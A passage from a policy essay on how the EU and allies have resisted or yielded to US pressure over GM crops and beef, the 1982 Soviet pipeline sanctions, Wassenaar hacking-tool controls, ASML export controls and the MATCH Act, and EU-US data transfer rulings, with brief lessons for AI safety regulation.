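By then the EU had ended the halt, resuming approvals in 2004 once its stricter rules on authorisation, labelling and tracing applied. It had planned to wait for such rules, so the record does not show that American pressure caused this.

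The EU's deadline to comply with the ruling was 11 January 2008. The United States then asked for permission to retaliate, the EU objected to the amount, and the matter went to arbitration. But the two sides had already agreed to ask the arbitrators to suspend their work so that talks could continue (WTO, 2008). The talks became a regular dialogue on access for biotech crops. In 2010 members of Congress were still considering whether to seek retaliation instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology*.

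The United States probably held back in part because retaliation would have been hard to calculate. In the beef case, the arbitrators counted only trade lost after the deadline for compliance. The same method applied to crops would have excluded losses from the EU's halt on approvals, which had ended almost four years before the deadline, and counted only losses from slow approvals and the remaining national bans. The beef tariffs had also been in force for more than eight years without changing the EU's policy.

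### Both restrictions in 2026

The EU has since faced much greater trade pressure than the WTO ever authorised. Under a July 2025 deal between President Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, the United States charges 15 percent on most EU exports, without WTO approval. The beef ban survived the deal. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) promises better access for American pork, bison and dairy products, among others, but does not mention beef. The Commission called its food safety standards a "clear red line", according to Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025).

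The statement also commits both sides to work on non-tariff barriers to food trade, which gives Washington a way to raise the subject again. In May 2026 the US trade representative's office said Brussels still had to deal with such barriers (Reuters, *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal*, 2026). EU governments gave the deal final approval on 25 June (The Straits Times, *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline*, 2026). That month Dittmer (2026) was still asking in *Dittmer's Take*, a column for American ranchers, whether beef would "get relief now".

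The EU has not reinstated its halt on crop approvals, but it has kept the strict approval system that replaced the halt. It imports genetically modified soya and maize, mostly for animal feed, while its farmers grow very little. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory.

The main change concerns gene editing, which can alter a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed on a law that treats many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules. The Commission proposed the law in July 2023, two years before the tariff deal, so the deal cannot have been the reason for it.

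## Export controls: when allies and Washington disagreed on what to restrict

The EU could keep its beef ban because it controlled its own market. With export controls, the United States has often tried to direct its allies' companies as well as its own. The allies have usually wanted fewer restrictions than Washington. West European governments did in 1982, when their companies were supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and the Netherlands does today over machines that make computer chips. In 2013, however, Britain and France wanted more controls on hacking tools. The US government accepted their proposal, then met so much opposition at home that it asked for the controls to be rewritten.

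### The Siberian gas pipeline

In 1981 several West European countries were arranging to buy gas through a new 3,000-mile pipeline from Siberia. Nephew (2019), in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*, cites estimates that Soviet gas would make up about 30 percent of the gas used in West Germany, France, Italy and Spain. The Reagan administration feared that Moscow would threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis and would spend the earnings on Western technology. The Europeans wanted to rely less on Middle Eastern oil, and their struggling engineering companies wanted the orders.

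In December 1981 Poland's Communist government declared martial law. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and stopped licensing exports of American oil and gas equipment to it. European companies were building compressors for a Soviet gas pipeline around a rotor that General Electric had patented, and GE could no longer supply it. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, values the blocked order at $175 million. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a licence from GE to make the rotors, and the December ban did not apply to it.

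For months the State Department used the threat of a wider ban to bargain with the Europeans. In May 1982 the Western governments agreed to charge the Soviet Union more for credit, but Reagan then refused to honour a related promise to support the French currency, and President François Mitterrand announced that France would do no more. On 18 June Reagan extended the ban to the overseas subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies making equipment under American licences.

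In a legal protest that August, the European Community (1982), forerunner of the EU, argued that a state may regulate its own territory and nationals, and that the companies affected were European and working in Europe. It said that goods and technology "do not have any nationality". It also pointed out that American law forbade American companies to help enforce other countries' boycotts.

The companies began to comply, as Drezner found foreign companies under American sanctions often do. Dresser Industries, based in Dallas, told its French subsidiary to stop work on the order. The European governments then intervened, according to Hardt and Gold's chronology.

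| Country | What the government did | What the companies shipped by early October | First American penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Ordered companies to honour their contracts; used a 1959 requisition law on Dresser's subsidiary | Three compressors | Ban on all American goods, services and technology for two companies |
| Britain | Used a 1980 law to order four companies, and later two more, to go ahead | Six turbines | Ban on American oil and gas equipment and technology |
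| Italy | Declared that contracts "will be honoured" | Two compressors | Same as for Britain |
| West Germany | Chancellor Helmut Schmidt said companies would keep to their agreements | Two turbines | Same as for Britain |

The later penalties were lighter because four senior American officials, including Shultz, had advised Reagan at the end of August to soften them. In September the House of Representatives passed a bill to end the sanctions, but under an amendment they would end only if the president certified that the Soviet Union was not using forced labour. On 13 November Reagan lifted both the December and the June measures.

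### Why the Europeans prevailed

The best evidence is the minutes of a meeting four days earlier, where American officials explained their reasons to each other (National Security Council, 1982). Shultz said that the sanctions had delayed the pipeline but that the Soviets would eventually finish it, and he did not want the sanctions still in place then because that would look like failure. The commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, said that the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken as companies found ways around them. He argued that if Washington kept the controls only on American companies, Alsthom-Atlantique would take GE's orders. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, replied that Alsthom had shown no sign of replacing GE in four months and that most observers thought it would need two years.

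Washington might have isolated one defiant government, but it now had to punish companies in four of its most important allies, and the bans also took sales from American suppliers. Each government's order to ship made it easier for the next government to give one, a process the political scientist Lisa Martin called "negative bandwagoning". The orders also gave companies a reason to ship that they would otherwise have lacked. Even Margaret Thatcher, a close friend of Reagan's, told parliament that it was "wrong" for one very powerful nation to stop companies fulfilling existing contracts.

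The Americans had also weakened their own case. Reagan kept selling grain to the Soviet Union because he had campaigned against a grain embargo. In 1981 he persuaded Japan's prime minister to stop Komatsu from selling pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union, and ten days later his Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American competitor, Caterpillar, to sell the Soviets similar machines. Europeans concluded that Washington wanted them to bear costs it would not bear itself.

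Resistance was one reason for the retreat, and the embargo's doubtful effectiveness was another. The Soviets were building their own turbines, and a Brookings economist told the Senate in July that the embargo was unlikely to cause significant delay. If the United States had been able to stop the pipeline for good, it might have tolerated the quarrel for longer.

Reagan got something in return for lifting the sanctions. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he announced that the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, would tighten existing controls on strategic goods and would work towards a common credit policy. But Weinberger had told the council that, apart from the pledge on gas, this was basically "an agreement to consider an agreement". The British and French foreign ministers said that lifting the sanctions was an American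 decision, not the result of a negotiation. When a reporter asked whether he had caved in, Reagan answered that the agreement was "what we set out to get", according to the Reagan Library. European companies signed Soviet contracts worth $1.5 billion in the next six months.

Washington's main tool was its power over exports. At the November meeting, General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the choice was not mainly a military matter, and nobody proposed using the defence guarantee as leverage. The Europeans therefore risked a trade dispute, not their security. Nephew, a former American sanctions official, doubted in 2019 that they would resist so firmly again, because he thought European governments had less political will to confront Washington and European companies generally obeyed American sanctions.

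### Britain, France and the hacking tools

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, campaigners showed that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. Roll Call's *Proposed Tech-Export Rules Bashed by Companies, Researchers* (2016) names products from Germany's FinFisher and France's Vupen. Britain and France proposed controls on such tools to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries, including the United States and Russia, that sets common lists of weapons and sensitive technology. Each member applies the lists through its own licensing law. Because the group works by consensus, Washington could have blocked the proposal, but it agreed in 2013.

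*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that the text defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defences, and then either extract data or make a program run outside instructions. Exporters needed a licence for the technology used to develop intrusion software and for the systems that create, deliver or control it, such as the kits companies sell to police and intelligence agencies. They did not need one for the intrusion software itself. A separate entry covered equipment for monitoring internet traffic.

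In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to apply these controls that went further than the agreed text. It would have required licences for commercial products that test a network's security by attacking it, and removed exemptions that would have covered many other security products. A researcher might have needed a licence to show a foreign colleague how an attack worked. Security companies said the underlying definition was also too broad, since many defensive programs modify the systems they protect. Human rights groups also opposed the rule, although they wanted surveillance controls. The department received almost 300 comments, and more than 100 members of Congress wrote to object, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*.

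The department dropped the draft. In March 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States had proposed removing the control on technology for developing intrusion software. But changing the list also needed consensus, and that December the American negotiators could not persuade the other members to accept narrower language. They succeeded a year later by asking for less. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the US rule that finally applied the agreement, sets out the three main changes:

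- The controls on equipment and software now apply to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower description that leaves out many defensive products.
- People may share technology for developing intrusion software without a licence if they do so to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack.
- Software that only provides basic updates is exempt.

The rest of the British and French proposal survived, so exporters may still need licences for command systems, the technology behind them and the equipment that monitors internet traffic. According to Mondaq's *BIS revises export controls on cybersecurity items used for malicious cyber activity*, the US rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. The EU had listed intrusion software by 2015. The US version also permits most exports without an individual licence. The main exceptions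 are sales to embargoed countries, to many governments and other buyers in countries of concern, and to buyers who the exporter has reason to know will break into a system without permission.

No source shows the United States threatening Britain or France over these controls. The opposition came mainly from American companies and researchers, and it improved the text. Waiting for the United States still weakened British and French policy, because a common list stops few sales if the largest member does not apply it. Even with the controls, European companies went on selling surveillance kits to Middle Eastern governments, Hinck notes. In 2024 Britain and France started a separate effort against hacking tools, and 27 countries had signed its non-binding code by July 2026, according to *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos 2026).

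An AI safety rule could repeat the drafting mistake. People who test models for dangerous abilities need methods that could also help someone misuse those abilities. A rule that restricts these methods without exempting testers would make models harder to check.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict chipmaking machines

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. ASML also leads in older immersion deep ultraviolet machines, which print through a thin layer of water and can still make fairly advanced chips. Japan's Nikon makes immersion machines too, and Tokyo Electron makes other chipmaking equipment.

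In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The machine would have needed a US licence if American parts had made up more than 25 percent of its value, but an audit found that they did not. The officials had to persuade the Dutch government instead, and it let the licence lapse in 2019. ASML never shipped the machine.

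In October 2022 the United States broadly restricted the chipmaking equipment its companies could sell to China, and pressed the Dutch and Japanese to follow. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. Neither rule mentioned China, and both governments said they were protecting their own security. American pressure was still probably the main cause, since the Dutch had approved the 2018 sale before Washington objected and the new rules followed months of American lobbying.

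### How far American rules reach

Washington could press hard because US law can apply to goods outside the United States. It covers American goods after export, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also cover goods made abroad with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. The 1982 sanctions used an early version of this approach against products made from American technical data. In 2020 the United States used the rule to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made in Taiwan.

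In October 2023 Washington claimed control over some of ASML's older immersion machines if they contained any American content and were going to certain advanced Chinese factories. ASML then had to ask Washington for licences to export these Dutch machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained the power to decide by adding those models to its own export control list, adopting a restriction that the Americans had already imposed. ASML, which called the change technical, went back to applying to The Hague.

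The same exchange shaped later exemptions. In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment going to certain Chinese factories, but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some thirty other countries. South Korea, which relies heavily on American protection, was not exempted, so an alliance was evidently not enough. The Netherlands and Japan had their own controls, which Washington considered adequate.

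### What the controls cost ASML

The controls have so far cost ASML much less than the dispute over them might suggest. China's share of its machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024, as Chinese factories bought what they still could and ASML filled old orders. The share fell to about a third in 2025. ASML estimated in early 2024 that the new rules would affect 10 to 15 percent of its sales to China that year. These figures do not measure what ASML might have sold without the restrictions, especially extreme ultraviolet machines, or the incentive for China to develop its own.

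The MATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would stop ASML selling or servicing many of its machines in China and put up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which cites the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. ASML's shares fell in early trading after members of Congress introduced the bill, Manufacturing Dive reported.

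### The MATCH Act

The U.S. Congress' *MATCH Act* (2026), or Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, would set a deadline for allies to adopt export controls as strict as American ones. Members of both parties sponsor the bill. They introduced it in the House on 2 April and aimed it especially at ASML and Tokyo Electron, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026).

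Under the bill described in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, US agencies would have 60 days after it became law to list the equipment and factories it covers. The Commerce Department would then have 150 days to negotiate matching controls with supplier countries, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. If those talks failed, it would have to extend the foreign direct product rule to any foreign machine with American software, technology or components, which means virtually every advanced chipmaking machine. The bill would remove much of the protection the Dutch and Japanese gained in 2024, although the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a Republican sponsor, says it includes a national security waiver if talks need more time.

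Ricketts' office argues that American controls are stricter than allied ones, so allied companies take the sales that American companies must refuse. The gap is clearest in maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service advanced machines in Chinese factories, while the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials cannot. A ban on servicing would affect machines that China has already bought, so it would slow Chinese chipmaking more than another limit on new sales. It would also end income that ASML could otherwise count on for years.

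The American case has a weakness much like the one Reagan's grain sales created in 1982. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful AI chips, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. American controls on chipmaking machines remained stricter than Dutch ones. But Washington was asking the Netherlands to give up more machine sales to keep China from making advanced chips, while American companies earned money by selling China such chips.

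The Dutch tried quiet diplomacy first. In June their ministers made their second trip to Washington in a short period to discuss the bill, and the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left the talks visibly irritated (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). By November the government was publicly calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

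On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. He said that if it passed, the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) cites Reuters and Bloomberg for this account. It appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that welcomes disputes between Washington and its allies.

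### Why a scarce machine brings both power and pressure

The Dutch can bargain because the United States needs ASML. Factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States use its machines to make the chips that American AI companies depend on, and no other company sells a substitute for its most advanced machines. Damaging ASML would hurt the United States too, which helps explain why Washington exempted Dutch exports in 2024.

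ASML has few competitors, which gives the Dutch bargaining power but also gives Washington more reason to press them to comply. If the Dutch stop selling a machine today, China cannot simply order the same one elsewhere. In 1982, by contrast, the Soviets could build or buy other turbines, so even full European compliance would probably not have stopped their gas pipeline.

ASML also depends on American technology, which gives the United States legal power over its exports. The Dutch cannot end that dependence quickly, but they can try to make Washington less willing to use that power, as Britain, France, Italy and West Germany did when they backed their companies together. German support matters because German companies supply ASML's lasers and optics. Japan's matters at least as much, since the bill would also restrict Japanese companies, but the Dutch minister named only European partners.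 If Japan accepted American terms first, the Netherlands would find it harder to refuse.

The dispute also differs from 1982 in ways that favour Washington. The Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence while Russia is at war in Europe. It also agrees that China should not have the most advanced machines, but disputes how much to restrict and who should decide.

The Dutch have used ASML's position for a modest aim, keeping control of their own licensing. Using it to get the United States to accept a frontier AI safety rule would mean threatening to withhold machines from the factories that make American AI companies' chips. Those factories are ASML's main customers, and the United States could respond by cutting off American parts or access to frontier AI models.

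## Data protection: Europe's privacy rules and American surveillance

The EU has influence over privacy because American companies want to handle its consumers' data, just as the Netherlands has some influence over Washington because of ASML's machines. Since 1995, EU law has generally prohibited sending personal data abroad unless it will be protected there. The EU has kept this rule although the United States has objected to it from the start. But the European Commission has repeatedly accepted American protection as good enough, and the EU's highest court has twice overruled the Commission.

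### Why data may not simply leave

The EU restricts transfers of personal data to other countries because companies could otherwise escape its privacy law by moving their records to a server abroad. It wrote this rule into a 1995 directive and then into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. According to Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), the simplest legal route for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data adequately. Companies can then send data there without further permission. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads "adequate" as "essentially equivalent" to protection within the EU.

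Without an adequacy decision, companies mostly rely on standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data on terms the Commission has written. The rules also make exceptions for necessary transfers, such as those needed to book a hotel abroad.

The United States had difficulty meeting the standard because it had no general federal privacy law for companies and its intelligence agencies could collect foreigners' data with few limits. Companies could not solve the surveillance problem by promising to treat their customers better, because a company cannot promise to disobey a lawful order from its own government.

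The first agreement, Safe Harbor, dealt only with companies. European governments held off enforcing the transfer rule while the Commission negotiated with the US Commerce Department, and the Commission approved the agreement in July 2000. American companies could receive data if they publicly promised to follow seven privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could punish those that broke the promise. A company could set the principles aside where national security required it. The European Parliament had asked for stronger terms but could not block the deal.

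### The bank-transfer vote

Parliament first used a veto over a data agreement with Washington in 2010. The dispute concerned SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries the messages banks use to make international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed large quantities of these messages from SWIFT's American data centre and searched them for terrorist financing. SWIFT then arranged to keep its European messages in Europe from the start of 2010, out of reach of the subpoenas, so Washington needed an agreement to keep getting them.

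EU governments signed a temporary agreement to share bank-transfer data with the United States on 30 November 2009, the day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament the power to reject it. Parliament did so on 11 February 2010, by 378 votes to 196, although the US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, had lobbied its president. Vice President Joe Biden addressed Parliament that May, and in July it approved a revised agreement by 484 votes to 109.

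The new text required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request, and placed an EU overseer in Washington. It did not end the bulk transfers, which had been the main objection. In 2011 the body that supervised Europol's handling of data reported that the written requests were too vague to check properly. In 2013, after the American contractor Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of US surveillance, Parliament voted to ask the Commission to suspend the agreement, but the Commission declined.

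### The article that disappeared

In late 2011 a draft of the GDPR leaked from the Commission. Under its Article 42, a company ordered by a foreign court or authority to hand over Europeans' data would have had to tell a European privacy regulator and get its permission first, unless a treaty covered the request. American companies would have faced conflicting laws, since US surveillance orders often forbid the recipient to tell anyone.

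The US government circulated objections to the draft. The proposal that the Commission published in January 2012 dropped the article but kept an explanatory paragraph about foreign laws. In June 2013, days after Snowden's first disclosures, the *Financial Times* reported that the Commission had removed the article after American lobbying.

This is one of the better-documented cases of a government holding back in advance, because drafts exist from before and after the lobbying and a later account connects them. The evidence doesn't prove that lobbying was the only cause. Other departments of the Commission had also criticised the draft, and the Commission might have dropped the article to avoid putting companies in an impossible position. Without the leak, the public would probably never have learned that the article existed.

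Snowden's disclosures revived the proposed limit on foreign orders for personal data. Parliament put a version back into its text, which passed in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. The final law, adopted in 2016, contains a weaker version as Article 48. It lets EU countries recognise or enforce a foreign order to disclose personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, but "without prejudice to other grounds for transfer". A company that has another legal ground under the GDPR can therefore comply without a regulator's permission in each case.

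### Schrems I and Schrems II

Snowden's documents described how the National Security Agency obtained users' communications from companies such as Facebook and Google. The agency's main legal authority for this was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Section 702 allowed the government to target foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. A special court approved the general procedures once a year.

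In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, asked the Irish data protection regulator to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused because the European Commission had already found American protection adequate. Schrems sued, and the Irish High Court referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

In October 2015 the Court of Justice annulled the decision behind Safe Harbor. It ruled that the Commission had never established that American law protected Europeans' data, only that companies had promised to. It also held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. Europeans, it found, had no way to challenge such access in court. The court also required national regulators to investigate complaints even where the Commission has found a country's protections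 adequate.

The United States responded with a law in February 2016 that let Europeans sue American agencies over some misuse of their records. The US government also gave written assurances about limits on surveillance and appointed an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints. On that basis, the Commission approved a second agreement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016.

Schrems continued his case, and in July 2020 the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield too. It found that Section 702 and a presidential order on spying abroad did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary. It also found that the ombudsperson was not independent of the government and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The court left standard contractual clauses in place but required companies to check whether foreign law let the recipient comply with them, and to stop sending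 data if it did not. This requirement also cast doubt on using the clauses to send data to companies covered by Section 702.

### The third agreement

The next agreement took three years. President Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a deal in principle in March 2022, and that October Biden signed Executive Order 14086. The order limits American intelligence collection to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. It also created a two-stage complaints system. An official in the office of the director of national intelligence investigates first, and the complainant can then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the agencies. Complainants are told that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy, but they are not told which.

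The Commission approved the resulting Data Privacy Framework in July 2023.

| Agreement | In force | Companies taking part | Who could hear a European's complaint about surveillance | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | July 2000 to October 2015 | More than 4,000 | Nobody | Annulled in Schrems I |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | More than 5,300 | An ombudsperson in the State Department | Annulled in Schrems II |
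| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | More than 3,700 in November 2026 | A review court inside the Justice Department | Upheld in 2025, under appeal |

Based on these dates, one agreement or another has been in force for about 22 and a half of the 26 years since July 2000. The rule remained in place throughout, but for most of that time it did not stop participating companies from receiving European data.

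The United States made concessions each time. A presidential order limits American spying on foreigners and provides a tribunal to enforce the limits, which is more than Denmark or Japan ever obtained over nuclear weapons. The order also protects American interests. It covers only countries that the US attorney general has designated, and one condition is that they allow commercial data to flow to the United States. If the EU stopped the flow, Washington could withdraw Europeans' right to complain to the tribunal.

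In September 2025 the General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, rejected a challenge to the new framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) reports that the General Court found the Data Protection Review Court sufficiently independent because the attorney general can dismiss its judges only for valid reasons. It did not matter to the General Court that the president, not Congress, had created the review court. The General Court also held that agencies do not need a judge's approval before collecting data in bulk if a court can review the collection afterwards.

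The General Court judged American law as it stood in 2023, when the Commission made its decision. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, notes that the Court of Justice has previously taken later developments into account. Doing so here could decide the case, because early in 2025 President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Allioui writes that this prevented the board from functioning. The attorney general must consult the board when appointing the review court's judges.

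Latombe appealed in October 2025. He challenges the independence of the review court, its creation by executive order, bulk collection without prior approval, and the president's power to secretly add purposes for bulk collection, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025). The United States and Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, are parties to the case. The court has also admitted Microsoft, which is defending the framework, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026).

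### An American ruling reopens the question

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without giving a reason. The FTC supervises how American companies treat European data, and the GDPR tells the Commission to consider whether a country has an independent supervisor. Schrems' campaign group, noyb, said the Commission had relied on the FTC 259 times in its decision allowing EU-US data transfers, and called on it to withdraw that decision in an orderly way (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). A month later the EU's privacy regulators asked the Commission to assess the ruling's effect, in a letter signed by their chair (Talus, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026).

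US and EU officials say the framework is safe. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the US Commerce Department, said the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and that complaints pass through several other stages first. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data (Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

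Greenstein's answer addresses whether the supervisor still has its powers, but the legal question is whether it is free of political control. Klingvall's distinction is stronger. The review court's judges are protected by an executive order, not by a statute that limits the president, so the Supreme Court's reasoning does not automatically apply to them. But a president can revoke an executive order. Verfassungsblog suggests that Trump could restore the FTC's independence for European data through a similar order, but considers that unlikely.

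Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, though the Congressional Research Service says surveillance already authorised can continue until the authorisation runs out, reportedly in March 2027. The expiry could help the Commission if Congress passes nothing similar. But two senior Republican senators have suggested filling any gap with an executive order, which might leave Europeans with fewer safeguards than before.

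### What the rule has cost

Most of the burden has fallen on companies, some of them European. After Schrems II, each data exporter had to assess American surveillance law itself, which a small business could hardly do. In 2022 the Austrian and French regulators decided that websites using Google Analytics, a tool for measuring visits, were illegally sending data to the United States. Schrems' group had filed 101 complaints about such transfers, naming European websites.

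The largest fine came in May 2023, when the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for continuing to transfer data to the United States. That was about 1 percent of Meta's revenue for the previous year. The Irish regulator had not proposed a fine, but its counterparts in other countries outvoted it. The Irish regulator also ordered Meta to stop the transfers within five months. Meta had warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe, but the new framework came into force before the deadline, so Meta never had to stop. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection.

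American threats over data protection have been milder than in most of the disputes over weapons or beef. The sharpest came after 2001, when the United States demanded passenger records from foreign airlines and threatened them with fines and the loss of landing rights. The EU agreed in 2004 to let the airlines comply. The Court of Justice annulled that agreement in 2006, but only because the EU had used the wrong legal power, and a replacement followed in 2007. The United States did not impose tariffs after either Schrems ruling.

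One reason is that a deadlock over data would have hurt both sides. American technology companies earn a large part of their income in Europe, and many European companies store their records with American cloud providers. If transfers had stopped, these companies would have lost business whatever the governments did next. As Drezner would expect, the prospect of shared losses made a threat less attractive to Washington. It also explains why the Commission was never keen to enforce the rule fully.

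### The Brussels effect

Many companies apply EU rules worldwide because one product for everyone is cheaper than two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. She argues that it depends on five conditions:

- The market is too large for companies to leave.
- Its regulators have the expertise and the powers to enforce their rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them can be sold almost anywhere.
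- The rules cover something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, as opposed to capital, which can.
- Companies find it impractical or expensive to treat the market separately.

The last condition is often the least likely to hold. In 2018 Microsoft gave customers everywhere the main rights that the GDPR gives Europeans, such as seeing and deleting their data. Facebook instead changed its contracts before the GDPR took effect, moving about 1.5 billion users in Asia, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere from its Irish company to its American one so that European law would not cover them. Some American newspapers blocked European readers. The last condition may matter just as much for AI models, if developers can cheaply offer Europeans a different version.

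EU rules also spread when other governments copy them. The transfer rule encourages this because a country whose law resembles the GDPR can get an adequacy decision. Japan added special rules for European data before it got one in 2019, and South Korea made its privacy regulator independent before it got one in 2021. Both countries depend on the United States for their defence, but they moved their privacy rules closer to the EU's.

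American surveillance has not changed in the same way. Microsoft can redesign its privacy settings but cannot exempt itself from an intelligence law. The EU could influence that law only indirectly, by threatening to cut American companies off from European data, which gave them a reason to lobby their government for an agreement. That pressure produced executive orders and a complaints system, but Congress never rewrote Section 702 to meet the European standard.

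### Why judges went further than governments

A private citizen could get a court to consider a question that the Commission preferred to avoid. Schrems did this without having to persuade a government. He complained to a regulator, and an Irish court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* notes that Latombe faced a higher bar because he sued in the EU courts directly and had to show that the decision affected him individually. The General Court rejected his arguments without deciding whether he had shown this.

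The judges also applied a law that politicians could not easily change. Privacy and data protection are rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has had the force of a treaty since December 2009, and changing an EU treaty requires the agreement of every member state. The Commission could remove Article 42 in response to American lobbying by editing its own draft, but it could not rewrite the Charter to save Safe Harbor. AI safety rules usually lack this protection because they rest mainly on ordinary laws that a later majority can weaken.

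Judges are not responsible for the alliance, whereas a minister who cuts off data transfers may need American intelligence the following week. Washington could argue its case before the Court of Justice, but it had nothing to offer the judges in exchange for a favorable ruling. They could leave the Commission to write the next data-transfer agreement and deal with the companies.

The United States has long complained, with some merit, that Europe applies a double standard to surveillance. The Court of Justice has ruled on American intelligence agencies, but its power over French or German ones is limited because EU treaties leave national security to each member state. It has restricted what member states can require telecoms companies to store for their security services, but it cannot supervise everything those services do. Europeans also benefit from intelligence that American agencies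 collect and share.

Going to court was slow, and the judges could not dictate what replaced the agreements they annulled. Safe Harbor lasted fifteen years, and each annulment led to a new agreement that kept data moving to the United States. The rulings made the Americans improve their offer but never forced the Commission to keep the data in Europe.

### Pressure on the rules in 2026

The Commission is now proposing to loosen the GDPR itself. Its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package of amendments to EU digital laws, is meant to save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information might fall outside the law even if someone could use it to identify a person.

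Member states rejected that change. Their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October, keeps the existing definition but would make it easier to train AI models on personal data, including some sensitive data, with safeguards. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position when governments agreed theirs, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The changes White describes do not affect the transfer rule.

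American pressure may have helped cause the package, but there is little evidence that it did. The Commission said it wanted to cut costs for European businesses, many of which had complained about the GDPR for years. Washington also wanted lighter rules, so it is hard to tell how much each influence mattered. The governments refused to narrow the definition, which suggests that any American influence was limited.

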